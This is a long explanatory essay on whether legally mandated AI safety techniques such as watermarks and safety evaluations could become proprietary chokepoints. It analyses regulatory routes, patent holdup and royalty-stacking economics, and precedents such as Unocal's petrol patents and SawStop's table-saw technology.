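# Could mandated AI safety techniques become proprietary chokepoints in technical standards?

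## How does an AI safety technique become a legal requirement, and who can own it?

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system less dangerous or its output easier to identify. Examples include tests for dangerous abilities, filters that block harmful output, training methods that teach a model to refuse certain requests, and watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI-generated content that software can recognise later. Until recently, developers chose which techniques to use. Laws in the European Union, China and some US states now require some of them, either directly or through technical standards. A required technique may belong to a company that can charge for it, restrict its use or keep it secret.

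The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires a small firm selling an image generator in the EU to mark its images in a form that software can read. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the general maximum fine for failing to do so at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two. The EU accepts a code of practice as evidence of compliance. In most cases, that code calls for digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If a larger rival held the patent on the only watermark that survives cropping and compression, and alone ran the software that detects it, the small firm would have to accept the rival's terms or persuade a regulator that a weaker watermark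 is enough.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets different firms build products that work together or meet a common level of quality. CSIS's *Standard Essential Patents and National Security*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, calls adoption "nominally voluntary", with firms following standards to cut development costs and reach larger markets. Standards are written by standards bodies such as ISO, whose members are national standards organisations and which covers almost every industry. ETSI works mainly on telecommunications, and IEEE, an engineers' association, wrote the standards behind Wi-Fi. CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies usually referred to together as CEN-CENELEC, write AI standards through a joint committee.

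These bodies work by consensus, mostly among experts whose employers have a stake in the result. CSIS argues that this makes the process hard for any single participant to manipulate. That seems fair for a telephone standard negotiated by dozens of rivals, but it is less reassuring when only one company has a mature technique to offer.

### From law to technique

An AI safety technique can gain legal force through five routes. From strongest to weakest, they are a statute that names the technique, a rule that incorporates a standard, a European harmonised standard, a code of practice that regulators accept as evidence, and a market default.

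A statute can impose a design requirement, which names the method, or a performance requirement, which sets the result and leaves the method open. None of the main AI laws names a particular watermarking algorithm or safety test. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) moves partway toward a design requirement by listing what a hidden disclosure in an image, video or audio file must convey (the provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier), but it lets the provider choose how to embed the disclosure.

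When a rule incorporates a technical standard, it requires compliance with that separate document, making the standard as binding as the rule itself. China does this for labels on AI-generated content through a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. California has adopted a looser version. From January 2027, large online platforms there must detect provenance data (embedded information about a file's origin) that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". The statute names neither the specification nor the body, so whichever specification the market adopts will gain legal force without another vote by the state legislature.

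A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests, CEN-CENELEC or ETSI writes, and the Commission then reviews and cites in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who must disprove conformity. Developers may show compliance without using the standard, but that can cost them more. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, provides an example. Makers of some regulated products may assess their own goods if they have applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they need an outside assessor unless they have also applied harmonised standards,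 or the Commission's own common specifications, covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements for such systems.

The AI standards are late. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the Act. CEN-CENELEC already calls it harmonised, but its legal effect depends on citation in the Official Journal. Two drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the joint AI committee and 35 in development.

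To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if its comment round goes well, and to address the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). An objection that a clause depends on somebody's patent could therefore be left until that next version. This hardly matters for EN 18286, because it covers quality management, such as governance and documentation, and it is hard to see how anyone could own that. A proprietary technique is more likely to enter the robustness and cybersecurity standards.

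Codes of practice look weaker. Independent experts draft them with the Commission's help, companies choose whether to sign, and the Omnibus states that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The EU has two AI codes, one for general-purpose models and one for marking and labelling AI-generated content. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the marking code adequate in July 2026, but Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) warns that signing is not a safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does.

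In practice, the marking code constrains providers more than its legal status suggests. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) allows signatures only to whole sections, so a provider cannot accept the metadata measure and decline the watermark. Firms that don't sign may have to identify gaps between their own measures and the code's, and should expect more requests for information, so the code is a benchmark for them too. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026), a database entry, classifies the voluntary code as a "design requirement", which seems about right. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026), and the signatories to the providers' section include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. If the Commission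 finds a marking code inadequate, the Omnibus lets it impose common rules instead.

The last route is the market default, where the law requires a result and developers converge on one tool because their competitors use it or regulators already know it. Some laws encourage this. California's hidden disclosure must be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". The EU's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images exempts a system not intended for that purpose if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus describes safeguards as adequate when they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. If one company's filter became the state of the art, other developers might have to match it.

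State laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, mostly let developers choose their safety techniques. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), which was published before the governor signed the bill.

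Legislatures can also repeal laws that give a technical framework legal weight. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes how Colorado's AI Act let companies that use AI for important decisions show "reasonable care" by following a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The governor signed the repeal on 14 May 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

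The table shows the status of the main duties in early December 2026. The Omnibus set the new European dates and postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were not ready. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives the timetable for California's disclosure rules.

| Duty | Main route to a technique | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU: mark AI-generated content | Code of practice | New systems since 2 August 2026; older ones since 2 December 2026 |
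| EU: duties on general-purpose models | Code of practice | Since August 2025 |
| EU: safeguards against non-consensual intimate images | Market default ("state of the art") | Since 2 December 2026 |
| EU: requirements for high-risk systems | Harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| China: label AI-generated content | Mandatory national standard | Since 1 September 2025 |
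| California: hidden disclosure and free detector | Market default, written into the statute | Since 2 August 2026 |
| California: platforms detect provenance data; cameras embed it | Specification from a standards body | Platforms 1 January 2027; cameras 1 January 2028 |
| California, New York, Illinois: frontier-model safety frameworks | Developer's choice | California since January 2026; the others from January 2027, with Illinois audits from 2028 |

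California's disclosure duty covers only providers with more than a million monthly users. In August 2026 the state senate was considering a bill, SB 1000, that would remove this threshold and extend the duty to small developers.

### Four kinds of control

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, even if they came up with it independently. It normally lasts twenty years from filing, and in exchange the owner must publish how the invention works. A standard-essential patent (SEP) covers technology that a standard requires, so anyone who implements the standard without a licence infringes the patent. CSIS counts more than 25,000 SEPs in the 5G telephone standard. Standards bodies rarely check whether a patent is essential, so an owner's declaration that it is essential is weak evidence.

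Because nobody can follow the standard without using the patented technology, patent owners routinely promise the standards body that they will license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise does not set a price, and CSIS notes that FRAND has no formal legal definition. The two sides negotiate, and go to court if they fail to agree. Under a royalty-free licence, users pay nothing, though the owner may attach other conditions, such as a licence to the user's own patents in return.

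Patent owners make the FRAND promise to a standards body. A European harmonised standard goes through such a body, but a code of practice or a market default need not. A company whose patented technique becomes the norm in either of those two ways may therefore have made no such promise. Users may well be most exposed under the routes with the least legal force.

Copyright covers expression (text, code, test questions) but not the underlying method. It applies to the standards themselves, which standards bodies often sell, and to evaluation suites, the sets of test items, scoring rules and software that measure a model's safety or dangerous abilities. A competitor can lawfully write a new test of the same ability, but its scores will not be comparable with the old test's, and a regulator used to the old test may not want it. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the EU's Court of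 Justice weakened the owners' position on the text of harmonised standards by finding an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law.

Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no expiry date, but it does not cover a rival who discovers the same information independently. Trade secrecy suits safety techniques because disclosure can make them less effective. An attacker who knows how a watermark detector works can often remove or forge the watermark more easily, and a test loses much of its value once developers have trained models on its questions. An owner can therefore have a sincere safety reason to withhold the same information it would withhold for profit, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason is behind the decision.

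A company can control keys, certificates or access without owning any intellectual property. Software that checks signed metadata accepts a signature only if the certificate behind it is on a list of trusted certificates, so whoever keeps that list decides which signers are trusted. A company could also publish its watermarking method under an open licence but keep the only key that can read the watermarks. California's statute partly limits this control by requiring providers to offer users a free detector that other software can call, although providers may restrict access to protect the security of their systems.

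### The test for a chokepoint

Plenty of required techniques have owners without giving anyone much power. A chokepoint is a technique that meets four conditions together:

1. Developers must use it in practice, by whichever route.
2. No workable substitute exists, meaning one that does the job at tolerable cost and that the regulator will accept.
3. One owner can withhold it, through any of the four kinds of control.
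4. No binding promise or rule limits the owner's terms.

Substitutes can be closer or more distant, and limits on terms can be stronger or weaker. A FRAND promise that a court will enforce counts as a limit, even if a small licensee can barely afford to sue. A statutory duty to provide a detector for free also counts. A company's announcement that it has no plans to charge counts only if others can hold the company to it.

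The image generator example from the beginning shows how the test works. The rival can refuse to license its patent, and the marking duty together with the code makes some watermark close to unavoidable. Whether the small firm faces a chokepoint then depends on whether a regulator would accept the weaker watermark and whether the rival has made a promise that the firm can enforce.

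## Why does a mandate strengthen the owner of a technique?

The owner of a technique can charge more when a customer would lose more by going without it. A firm that is still choosing a watermark for its image generator loses little if one owner refuses to license its watermark, because the firm can pick another. Once the firm has built its product around that watermark, it would have to rebuild the product if the owner refused. If the law then requires that specific watermark, the firm would have to stop selling the product altogether. The owner can therefore charge more at each stage, even though the watermark hasn't improved.

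### From competition to commitment

Economists call it holdup when an owner charges more for its technique than it was worth before users committed to it. Farrell, Hayes and colleagues (2007), in *Standard Setting, Patents, and Hold-Up*, trace holdup to "a gap between economic commitments and subsequent commercial negotiations". The risk appears when one party invests in something useful only with a particular partner before the two have agreed on all the terms.

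While a standards body is still choosing, several techniques may compete for a place in the standard. An owner that asks too much loses to a rival, so its price cannot rise far above the technique's advantage over the next best one. Once the body chooses, firms build the technique into their products, their auditors test it, and their customers buy tools that work with it. Much of this spending would be wasted if a firm changed techniques, so the owner can now charge for the cost of switching as well as the technique's advantage. *The Role of Antitrust in Preventing Patent Holdup* (Shapiro and Lemley, 2020) credits the general idea to the economist Oliver Williamson, who described how competition before a commitment can turn into monopoly after it.

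Signing a licence before committing would avoid much of this, but the firm often cannot, because the patent has not been issued yet, the firm does not know about it, or the owner has not disclosed it.

A mandate also commits developers that have spent nothing on a technique, because a newcomer must use it to sell in the regulated market. *Demystifying Patent Holdup* (Cotter, Hovenkamp and Siebrasse, 2019) describes the causes of holdup as changes in economic circumstances over time. A new law is one such change.

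### A worked example

A hypothetical developer needs a one-year licence for a technique that is worth $0.2m more to it over the year than the best rival technique. Once the developer has built the technique in, replacing it would cost $1.5m. Selling in the regulated market earns it $10m in profit before royalties.

| Situation | What the developer loses if the owner refuses | Most it would pay | Royalty under an even split |
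|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | The technique's advantage | $0.2m | $0.1m |
| After adoption | The advantage and the switching cost | $1.7m | $0.85m |
| The law bars sale without the technique | All profit from the market | $10m | $5m |

In the last column, the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, which is the usual starting assumption in bargaining theory. On that assumption, the owner earns fifty times as much under the legal bar as under competition.

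The example is heavily simplified. It assumes one owner and one developer, who both know all the figures, and a patent that is certainly valid. Licensing costs the owner nothing, and no promise or court limits the price it can charge. The owner does not expect to deal with the developer again, and the developer has nowhere else to earn the $10m.

The length of the licence also matters. Under a five-year licence, the developer would still pay for switching only once, so its ceiling after adoption would fall from $1.7m to $0.5m a year. Under the legal bar, the ceiling stays at $10m a year for as long as the law and the patent both last.

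Most rules are less strict than the one in the table's last row. Suppose instead that the regulator would accept the rival technique but take six months to approve it. The developer would lose $5m in profit while it waited, spend $1.5m on switching, and lose $0.1m from using the weaker technique for the rest of the year. It would pay up to $6.6m to avoid being refused a licence, and an even split gives a fee of $3.3m. The owner keeps much of its power when a substitute is approved late, so the speed of approval matters nearly as much as the wording of the rule.

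### Why a weak patent still pays

Patents are often of doubtful validity, but a doubtful patent can still be valuable because its owner can threaten an injunction, a court order to stop selling the infringing product. *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) models how this threat changes the royalty that two firms agree on before any trial.

The starting benchmark is the royalty that the parties would agree to without holdup. It equals θ × B × V, where θ is the probability that a court would find the patent valid and infringed, B is the owner's share of the gains from a deal, and V is the value per unit that the patented feature adds over the next best alternative. If θ is 40%, B is one half and V is $1, the benchmark is $0.20 per unit.

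Now suppose the product earns a margin, M, of $10 per unit. Redesigning it to avoid the patent would cost 20% of the feature's total value (C), and an injunction would keep it off the market long enough to lose 10% of its sales over the patent's life (L). If the firm's best fallback is to fight in court and redesign only if it loses, the negotiated royalty exceeds the benchmark by

C + L × (M − V)/V = 0.2 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.1, or 110%.

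The royalty is then $0.42 instead of $0.20. Most of the excess comes from the second term, because an injunction stops sales of the whole product, not just the feature. A patent with a 40% chance of winning in court carries a 40% chance of that larger loss, and the firm will pay to avoid the risk. Lemley and Shapiro also consider a feature that adds no value because an equally good free alternative existed when the firm designed its product. With the same margin and lost sales, and a redesign cost of $0.20 per unit, the patent owner still collects $0.24.

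If a mandate forbids any redesigned version, the firm loses all its sales, so L is 100% and the redesign cost drops out of the formula. The royalty becomes θ × B × M, which is $2.00 per unit, ten times the benchmark. In the invented example, a patent with only a 40% chance of succeeding in court would earn its owner $2m a year.

Early disclosure helps less than one might expect. A firm that learns of a doubtful patent in time can design around it, but it then loses the feature for certain, even though the patent might have been invalid. If designing around is the firm's best fallback, the negotiated royalty includes no discount for that doubt. The royalty exceeds the benchmark by (1 − θ)/θ, where θ is the patent's chance of being upheld in court. The excess is 100% if that chance is one in two and 200% if it is one in three. Lemley and Shapiro conclude that standards bodies cannot rely on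 disclosure alone to protect users from weak patents. Users may not challenge weak patents either, since one firm pays the legal bill and all its competitors share the benefit. Under a mandate, those competitors could include every other developer in the regulated market.

J. Gregory Sidak objected, in *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, that the model gives all the bargaining power to the patent owner. That does not seem right for the published version, where the percentage overcharge is the same whatever share the owner takes. Sidak's stronger point is that weaker injunctions may reduce the incentive to invent, which matters to a society that wants better safety techniques.

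US courts have granted injunctions less readily since the Supreme Court's *eBay* decision in 2006, which Shapiro and Lemley credit with greatly reducing the threat of holdup. The decision gives developers little protection when an owner controls a technique through secrecy or keys. A developer can use a patented technique without a license and dispute the claim later, but it cannot use a detector that the owner has not switched on. The owner therefore doesn't need an injunction to block the developer, and the developer can't bargain for a lower fee by arguing that the owner's legal claim is doubtful.

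### When several owners each charge a royalty

A developer may need more than one licence, because different companies could own necessary parts of the signed metadata and the watermark in the EU's marking code. Separate royalties then build up on one product, which is called royalty stacking, and the total can be higher than a single monopolist would charge.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the finished product sells Q = A − R units, where R is the total royalty per unit and A is the number that would sell without royalties. Developers pass the full royalty on to customers. Each of N owners controls one indispensable technique and sets its own royalty, r, taking the others' royalties as given.

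An owner earns r × (A − R). If it raises r by a small amount, it gains that amount on each of the Q units still sold, but it loses r on every sale that disappears. Each extra dollar of royalty costs one sale, so the owner stops raising its price when r = Q, that is, when r = A − R. All owners face the same problem and choose the same royalty, so R = N × r. Substituting gives r = A − N × r, and therefore

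r = A/(N + 1), R = N × A/(N + 1), Q = A/(N + 1).

With A = 10 and four owners, each owner charges 2, so the total royalty is 8 and output is 2. A single owner of all four techniques would charge 5, sell 5 units and earn 25, while the four separate owners earn 16 between them. An owner that raises its royalty keeps the whole increase, but the lost sales also reduce the other three owners' income.

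Lemley and Shapiro reach the same result in a different form, finding that output under N owners is 2/(N + 1) times output under one. Owners could avoid the loss by licensing together in a patent pool at an agreed rate, but each is tempted to stay outside and charge separately. Lemley and Shapiro cite work by Anne Layne-Farrar and Josh Lerner, who found that in some pools as many as half to two-thirds of the eligible owners had not joined.

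The result assumes that owners set per-unit royalties independently and that each technique is indispensable. Negotiation can weaken it, because royalties already owed to other owners reduce a developer's margin and leave less for the next owner to threaten. Einer Elhauge goes further, arguing in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?* that stacking tends to leave royalties at or below the best level for society. A mandate mainly affects the assumption of indispensability, because developers can no longer drop a method named in the rule when its price rises.

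### When the owner is also a competitor

An owner that also sells a competing product can profit from its licensees' difficulties as well as from royalties, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. A per-unit royalty pushes up the rivals' prices, and some of their customers switch to the owner, which pays no royalty.

In the worked example, suppose the owner also sells an image generator and would gain $4m in profit if the developer left the market. The owner will not license for less than $4m. The developer will still pay up to $10m, so splitting the difference gives a royalty of $7m instead of $5m. If the owner expected to gain more than $10m from the developer's departure, perhaps because it could then raise its own prices, no royalty would suit both sides and the owner would refuse to license.

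Besides charging a high price, the owner could give rivals slow access to a detector, delay technical support, or demand a free licence to their patents in return. A regulator might find any of these harder to spot than a high royalty.

An owner that sells products can be sued in return, because its products may infringe others' patents. According to Lemley and Shapiro, manufacturers partly protect themselves by threatening such countersuits. Semiconductor firms acquire patents more aggressively when other companies hold many of the rights they need. A large AI developer could do the same. A small developer with few patents has little to threaten with, so an owner may treat its large and small competitors very differently.

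### Has holdup happened?

Critics have tested the theory's predictions, mostly on phones and computers. Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup*, reasoned that if owners of standard-essential patents (SEPs) overcharge, quality-adjusted prices should stagnate in industries that rely on those patents. On this measure, a phone that costs the same but does twice as much has fallen in price. They also reasoned that court decisions that weakened SEP owners should have sped up innovation. They found no support for either prediction. Industries that rely on SEPs had the fastest quality-adjusted price declines in the US economy.

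*The Fallacies of Patent-Holdup Theory* (Galetovic and Haber, 2017) uses falling prices as a measure of innovation. By that measure, from 1997 to 2013 phone equipment improved 10% a year faster than the economy-wide average, and portable computers 31% a year faster. Between 1994 and 2013, the number of owners of standard-essential patents in mobile phones rose from 2 to 128. Under the royalty-stacking formula, 128 separate owners would cut output to less than 2% of what a single owner would choose, but output grew sixty-two-fold over that period and prices dropped quickly.

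Measured royalties are equally hard to reconcile with the theory. Galetovic and Haber report that the 21 largest patent licensors in mobile phones together collected 3.3% of a phone's average selling price in 2015, a share that had been fairly stable since at least 2007. When researchers put actual prices and quantities into the stacking models, the predicted royalties were more than twenty times as high, about four-fifths of a smartphone's price. Estimates that include payments in kind and swapped licences are slightly higher than 3.3%, at between 4% and 5%.

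This evidence seems decisive against the simple stacking model as a description of phones, but less so against the bargaining model. On a $300 phone, 3.3% is about $10, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether the patents were worth more or less than $10 before the industry adopted them. Falling prices show that technical progress outweighed any overcharge, but they don't rule one out.

Defenders of the theory reply that prices might have fallen even faster without holdup. Compass Lexecon (2022), an economics consultancy, describes a version of this reply in which investment must be lower than it would be without holdup. The reply may be true, but nobody can observe what investment would have been without holdup, so the theory is very hard to test.

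*Much Ado About Hold-Up* (Contreras, 2019) argues that holdup cases may be scarce because standards bodies and competition authorities had already taken measures against holdup, much as a low infection rate may reflect good public health. Contreras adds that markets can thrive even when firms behave anticompetitively, as those for steel, coal and sugar did in some periods. Shapiro and Lemley list many of the restraints that arrived between 2006 and 2016, including the *eBay* decision, rulings that tied damages more closely to an invention's own value, and stricter licensing rules at IEEE. These restraints explain only part of the scarcity, because phone royalties were already low in 2007, before most of them existed, although FRAND promises were older.

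The direct evidence of holdup consists largely of individual disputes. In 2006 the maker of the BlackBerry phone paid $612.5m to settle a patent suit, eighteen times what a jury had awarded. The award covered only part of the patents' remaining life, but Lemley and Shapiro think adding royalties for the later years would still have left the total well below the settlement. Vincenzo Denicolò and colleagues dispute this use of the case. Brian Love, Yassine Lefouili and Christian Helmers (2024) reported opportunistic behaviour by SEP owners in US court records. *Response to United Kingdom Intellectual Property Office Open Consultation* (2025), a submission by current and former judges, former officials and academics, objects that the study counts defendants' own accusations and ordinary requests for injunctions as holdup. If so, the study shows how often the parties used these tactics but not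 whether anyone overpaid.

Both camps have industry ties. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded Lemley and Shapiro's 2007 article. The Hoover Institution programme that supported Galetovic and Haber lists Microsoft, Pfizer and Qualcomm among its major donors, and Galetovic had consulted for Ericsson. Qualcomm and Ericsson are major licensors of phone patents.

### Holdout: the user's side of the bargain

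Users of a patented technique can also behave opportunistically, by delaying or refusing a licence because enforcement is slow or costly. This is called holdout. A firm that uses the technique without permission keeps selling while the owner pays for lawsuits in several countries. If the firm loses and the court orders only the royalty it would have paid anyway, waiting has cost it little beyond legal fees. If the owner sues only half of such firms, they pay half the proper royalty on average.

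Barnett and O'Connor (2023) present the owners' case in *Intellectual Property and Competition Policy in Global Wireless Markets*. Four or five companies provide more than 80% of the most important technology in mobile standards, while more than 1,000 firms use it. Unlicensed use is common, and there is no worldwide system for enforcing patents. The 2025 *Response* cites a study by Kirti Gupta and Urška Petrovčič (2024), which found at least 54 cases in five countries over a decade where courts concluded that a user had engaged in holdout. A court's finding is stronger evidence than a litigant's accusation, but the count does not show how common holdout is. Shapiro and Lemley, in a discussion titled "The Patent Holdout Chimera", are unpersuaded.

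Low phone royalties of 3.3% could therefore mean that owners charge fairly, that restraints on owners work, or that users underpay.

### Do lessons from phones apply to mandates?

The strongest challenge to applying holdup theory anywhere comes from Galetovic and Haber, who argue that the theory confuses holdup with market power. Holdup in the strict sense means taking revenue that a firm needs to replace its equipment. A firm that suffers it will not reinvest, so holdup cannot last. Market power lets an owner take profits beyond what is needed for replacement, year after year.

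That criticism is no defence for the owner of a legally required technique. In the worked example, a newcomer would face the same $5m royalty demand as a firm that has already invested, so the royalty does not depend on trapping the firm that invested. It is closer to an exercise of market power, which comes from the rule rather than the quality of the invention. Galetovic and Haber accept that market power can last.

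The 2025 *Response* attributes moderate phone royalties to two restraints on owners. Before adoption, owners had to offer attractive terms because manufacturers could often choose a competing standard. After adoption, owners wanted goodwill because they would soon ask the same manufacturers to adopt the next generation. This would explain why royalty rates stayed roughly constant from 2G to 5G.

A design requirement weakens both restraints. The owner has to convince the people who draft the rule, and they do not pay the royalty. California's refiners faced this problem when Unocal, an oil company, asserted patents on cleaner petrol that the state required. Drafters can demand a licensing promise before they name a technique, but they have to know that a patent exists and think to ask. Goodwill also matters less when users cannot decline the next version. An owner that wants its technique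 in a revised code or another country's law still has a reason to keep its terms moderate.

Phone patent owners had also made FRAND promises, which may be missing when a technique is required by a code of practice or becomes a market default. The low royalties are good evidence of what happens when owners face competition, repeated dealings and licensing promises together, but much weaker evidence of what happens when the owner of a required technique faces none of these.

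Mandates bring one restraint on owners that phone makers never had. The authority that made a technique compulsory can accept a substitute, repeal the rule or delay the deadline, as the EU did with its high-risk requirements. An owner that demanded half an industry's profits would invite one of these responses, but an owner that demanded less might not, particularly if large developers could afford its royalty and only small ones struggled to pay.

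A mandate also affects holdout, in which a developer uses a patented technique without taking a licence. Developers that must document how they comply will find it harder to hide their use of the technique, which helps the owner. But a court may hesitate to halt a product for infringement when the law required its maker to use the technique. If the owner controls the technique through a secret or a key instead, holdout is hardly possible, and the developer must accept the owner's terms or find another method that the regulator will approve.

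## What happened when governments mandated patented technology before?

US regulators have faced the problem of patented techniques in petrol, power tools, air pollution and prescription drugs. These four cases can show how a mandate helps a patent owner and what limits the owner's advantage. They are weak evidence of how often trouble occurs, because when an owner licenses everyone cheaply or rivals find a substitute, nobody sues and few people write about it.

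### Unocal and California's cleaner petrol

In late 1988, California's legislature told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to find cost-effective ways to cut vehicle emissions. CARB chose to regulate the composition of petrol. It ran no studies of its own for the main set of rules and relied on the oil industry's research, including Unocal's.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, described what happened next in its complaint, *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2003). The complaint makes allegations, and Unocal disputed important parts of it.

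Unocal's scientists had measured how the properties of petrol affect exhaust fumes. One property they stressed was T50, the temperature at which half the fuel has evaporated. The company applied for a patent on its findings in December 1990. In June 1991 it presented the research to CARB, whose draft specifications earlier that month had included no T50 limit. Unocal's managers had decided beforehand not to mention the patent application. In August the company wrote to CARB that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to anyone who asked. CARB used Unocal's equations to set a T50 limit. In November 1991 it adopted limits on eight properties of petrol, including five covered by Unocal's pending patent claims.

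In March 1992, four months after CARB adopted the rules, Unocal amended its patent claims while the patent office was still examining them, and the new claims matched the rules more closely. By July it knew that the patent office had allowed most of them, but it did not tell CARB. That year it also opposed a two-year exemption for small refiners, arguing that the exemption would make the rules less cost-effective. The patent office issued the first patent in February 1994, but Unocal did not announce it until January 1995. By then refiners had spent billions of dollars converting their plants. The FTC called this a "patent ambush", a term for hiding a patent while others write a standard and asserting it afterwards.

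Six large refiners sued to invalidate the patent and lost. A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon for petrol sold between March and July 1996, and the refiners paid $91m in damages, costs and legal fees. A court later extended that rate to all their infringing petrol. Unocal offered licences at 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon, depending on volume, to companies that had not fought it in court. The FTC estimated that a royalty of 5.75 cents on all of California's summer petrol would cost more than $500m a year, while Unocal expected to collect up to $150m a year. Unocal's own economist testified that drivers would bear 90% of any royalty.

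The refiners had few ways to push back. After Unocal sold its West Coast refineries in 1997, they could not threaten its petrol business with countersuits. At the urging of Unocal and other companies, CARB had also let refiners sell any blend that a mathematical model predicted would pollute no more than the standard one. But T50 was one of the model's inputs, and Unocal announced that its patent covered many of the blends that refiners would find practical. According to the FTC, refiners could not make large volumes of compliant petrol outside the patents without substantial extra cost, and CARB could no longer change its rules enough to help them. The industry had already rebuilt itself around the original rule, which made CARB's power to accept substitutes much less useful.

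In a filing published by the FTC (2004), Unocal responded that calling its data "non-proprietary" meant the data were no longer confidential, but did not give anyone a free licence to its patents. In a later filing, also published by the FTC (2005), it argued that CARB would have regulated T50 anyway and had no viable alternative that would have reduced infringement.

The second answer is a reasonable defence against a charge of deception. But if Unocal was right, California needed the patented fuel whether or not anyone lied, and refiners would have depended on the patent either way. Disclosure would still have given CARB and the refiners a chance to bargain over a price before they were committed. CARB did consider royalties when it knew about them. An industry cost study it used included royalties on other companies' patents.

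The FTC never decided who was right. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint in November 2003, the full Commission revived it in July 2004, and a trial ended in January 2005 without a ruling. Meanwhile, Chevron was buying Unocal for about $18bn, and the FTC was reviewing the deal. In June 2005 the FTC announced a settlement of both matters. Chevron and Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents, drop their lawsuits and dedicate the patents to the public, but did not admit breaking the law. Fuel buyers also brought class actions, which settled for $48m, according to Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side.

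The settlement gave the FTC everything it had asked for in the deception case, but it came more than ten years after Unocal announced the first patent. The merger also gave the FTC leverage it would not normally have over a patent owner. Chevron was one of the refiners that had fought the patent, so it probably gave up less than Unocal would have by settling alone.

### SawStop and the table-saw rule

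Table saws injure tens of thousands of Americans a year. SawStop, a US manufacturer, sells saws that detect skin touching the blade and stop the blade within milliseconds. In 2003 Stephen Gass and others associated with the company petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require saws that reduce such injuries.

The CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in the Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Its performance requirement limited the depth of cut to 3.5 mm when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approached the blade at one metre per second. The CPSC estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce the severity of about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28bn to $2.32bn.

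Bosch, a larger toolmaker, had already tried another method. Its REAXX saw used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table, which left the blade undamaged. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe US patents. In January 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing and selling the saw because, despite its different method, it infringed two SawStop patents.

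In *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, the Power Tool Institute, the rival makers' trade association, argued that if nobody could avoid SawStop's patents, the CPSC would in effect be imposing a design standard. It counted about 75 active US patents, some lasting into the 2030s. It also reported that SawStop had once asked for 8% of the retail price of every saw with the technology, and that in 2014 the company declined to tell UL, a standards and testing organisation, which of its patents a proposed saw standard would require.

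An 8% royalty would come to $32 on a $400 saw, while the CPSC expected the extra parts to add $58 to $74 to the cost of making one. The rate is also more than twice the 3.3% of a phone's price that the largest phone licensors together collected. But 8% was SawStop's opening demand, and negotiations usually lower opening demands.

For some competitors, the main obstacle may have been SawStop's refusal to license its technology rather than the price. Stanley Black & Decker, another toolmaker, told the CPSC that SawStop had refused licences to Grizzly, a saw maker, since 2002 and to Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009, according to the trade blog ToolGuyd. Stanley said that SawStop feared losing sales of its own saws. This is a competitor's allegation, but Gass wrote in a court document, which the Power Tool Institute quotes, that "we have declined various offers to license our technology". Refusing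 would make sense if SawStop earned more as the only seller of safe saws than it would by licensing rivals.

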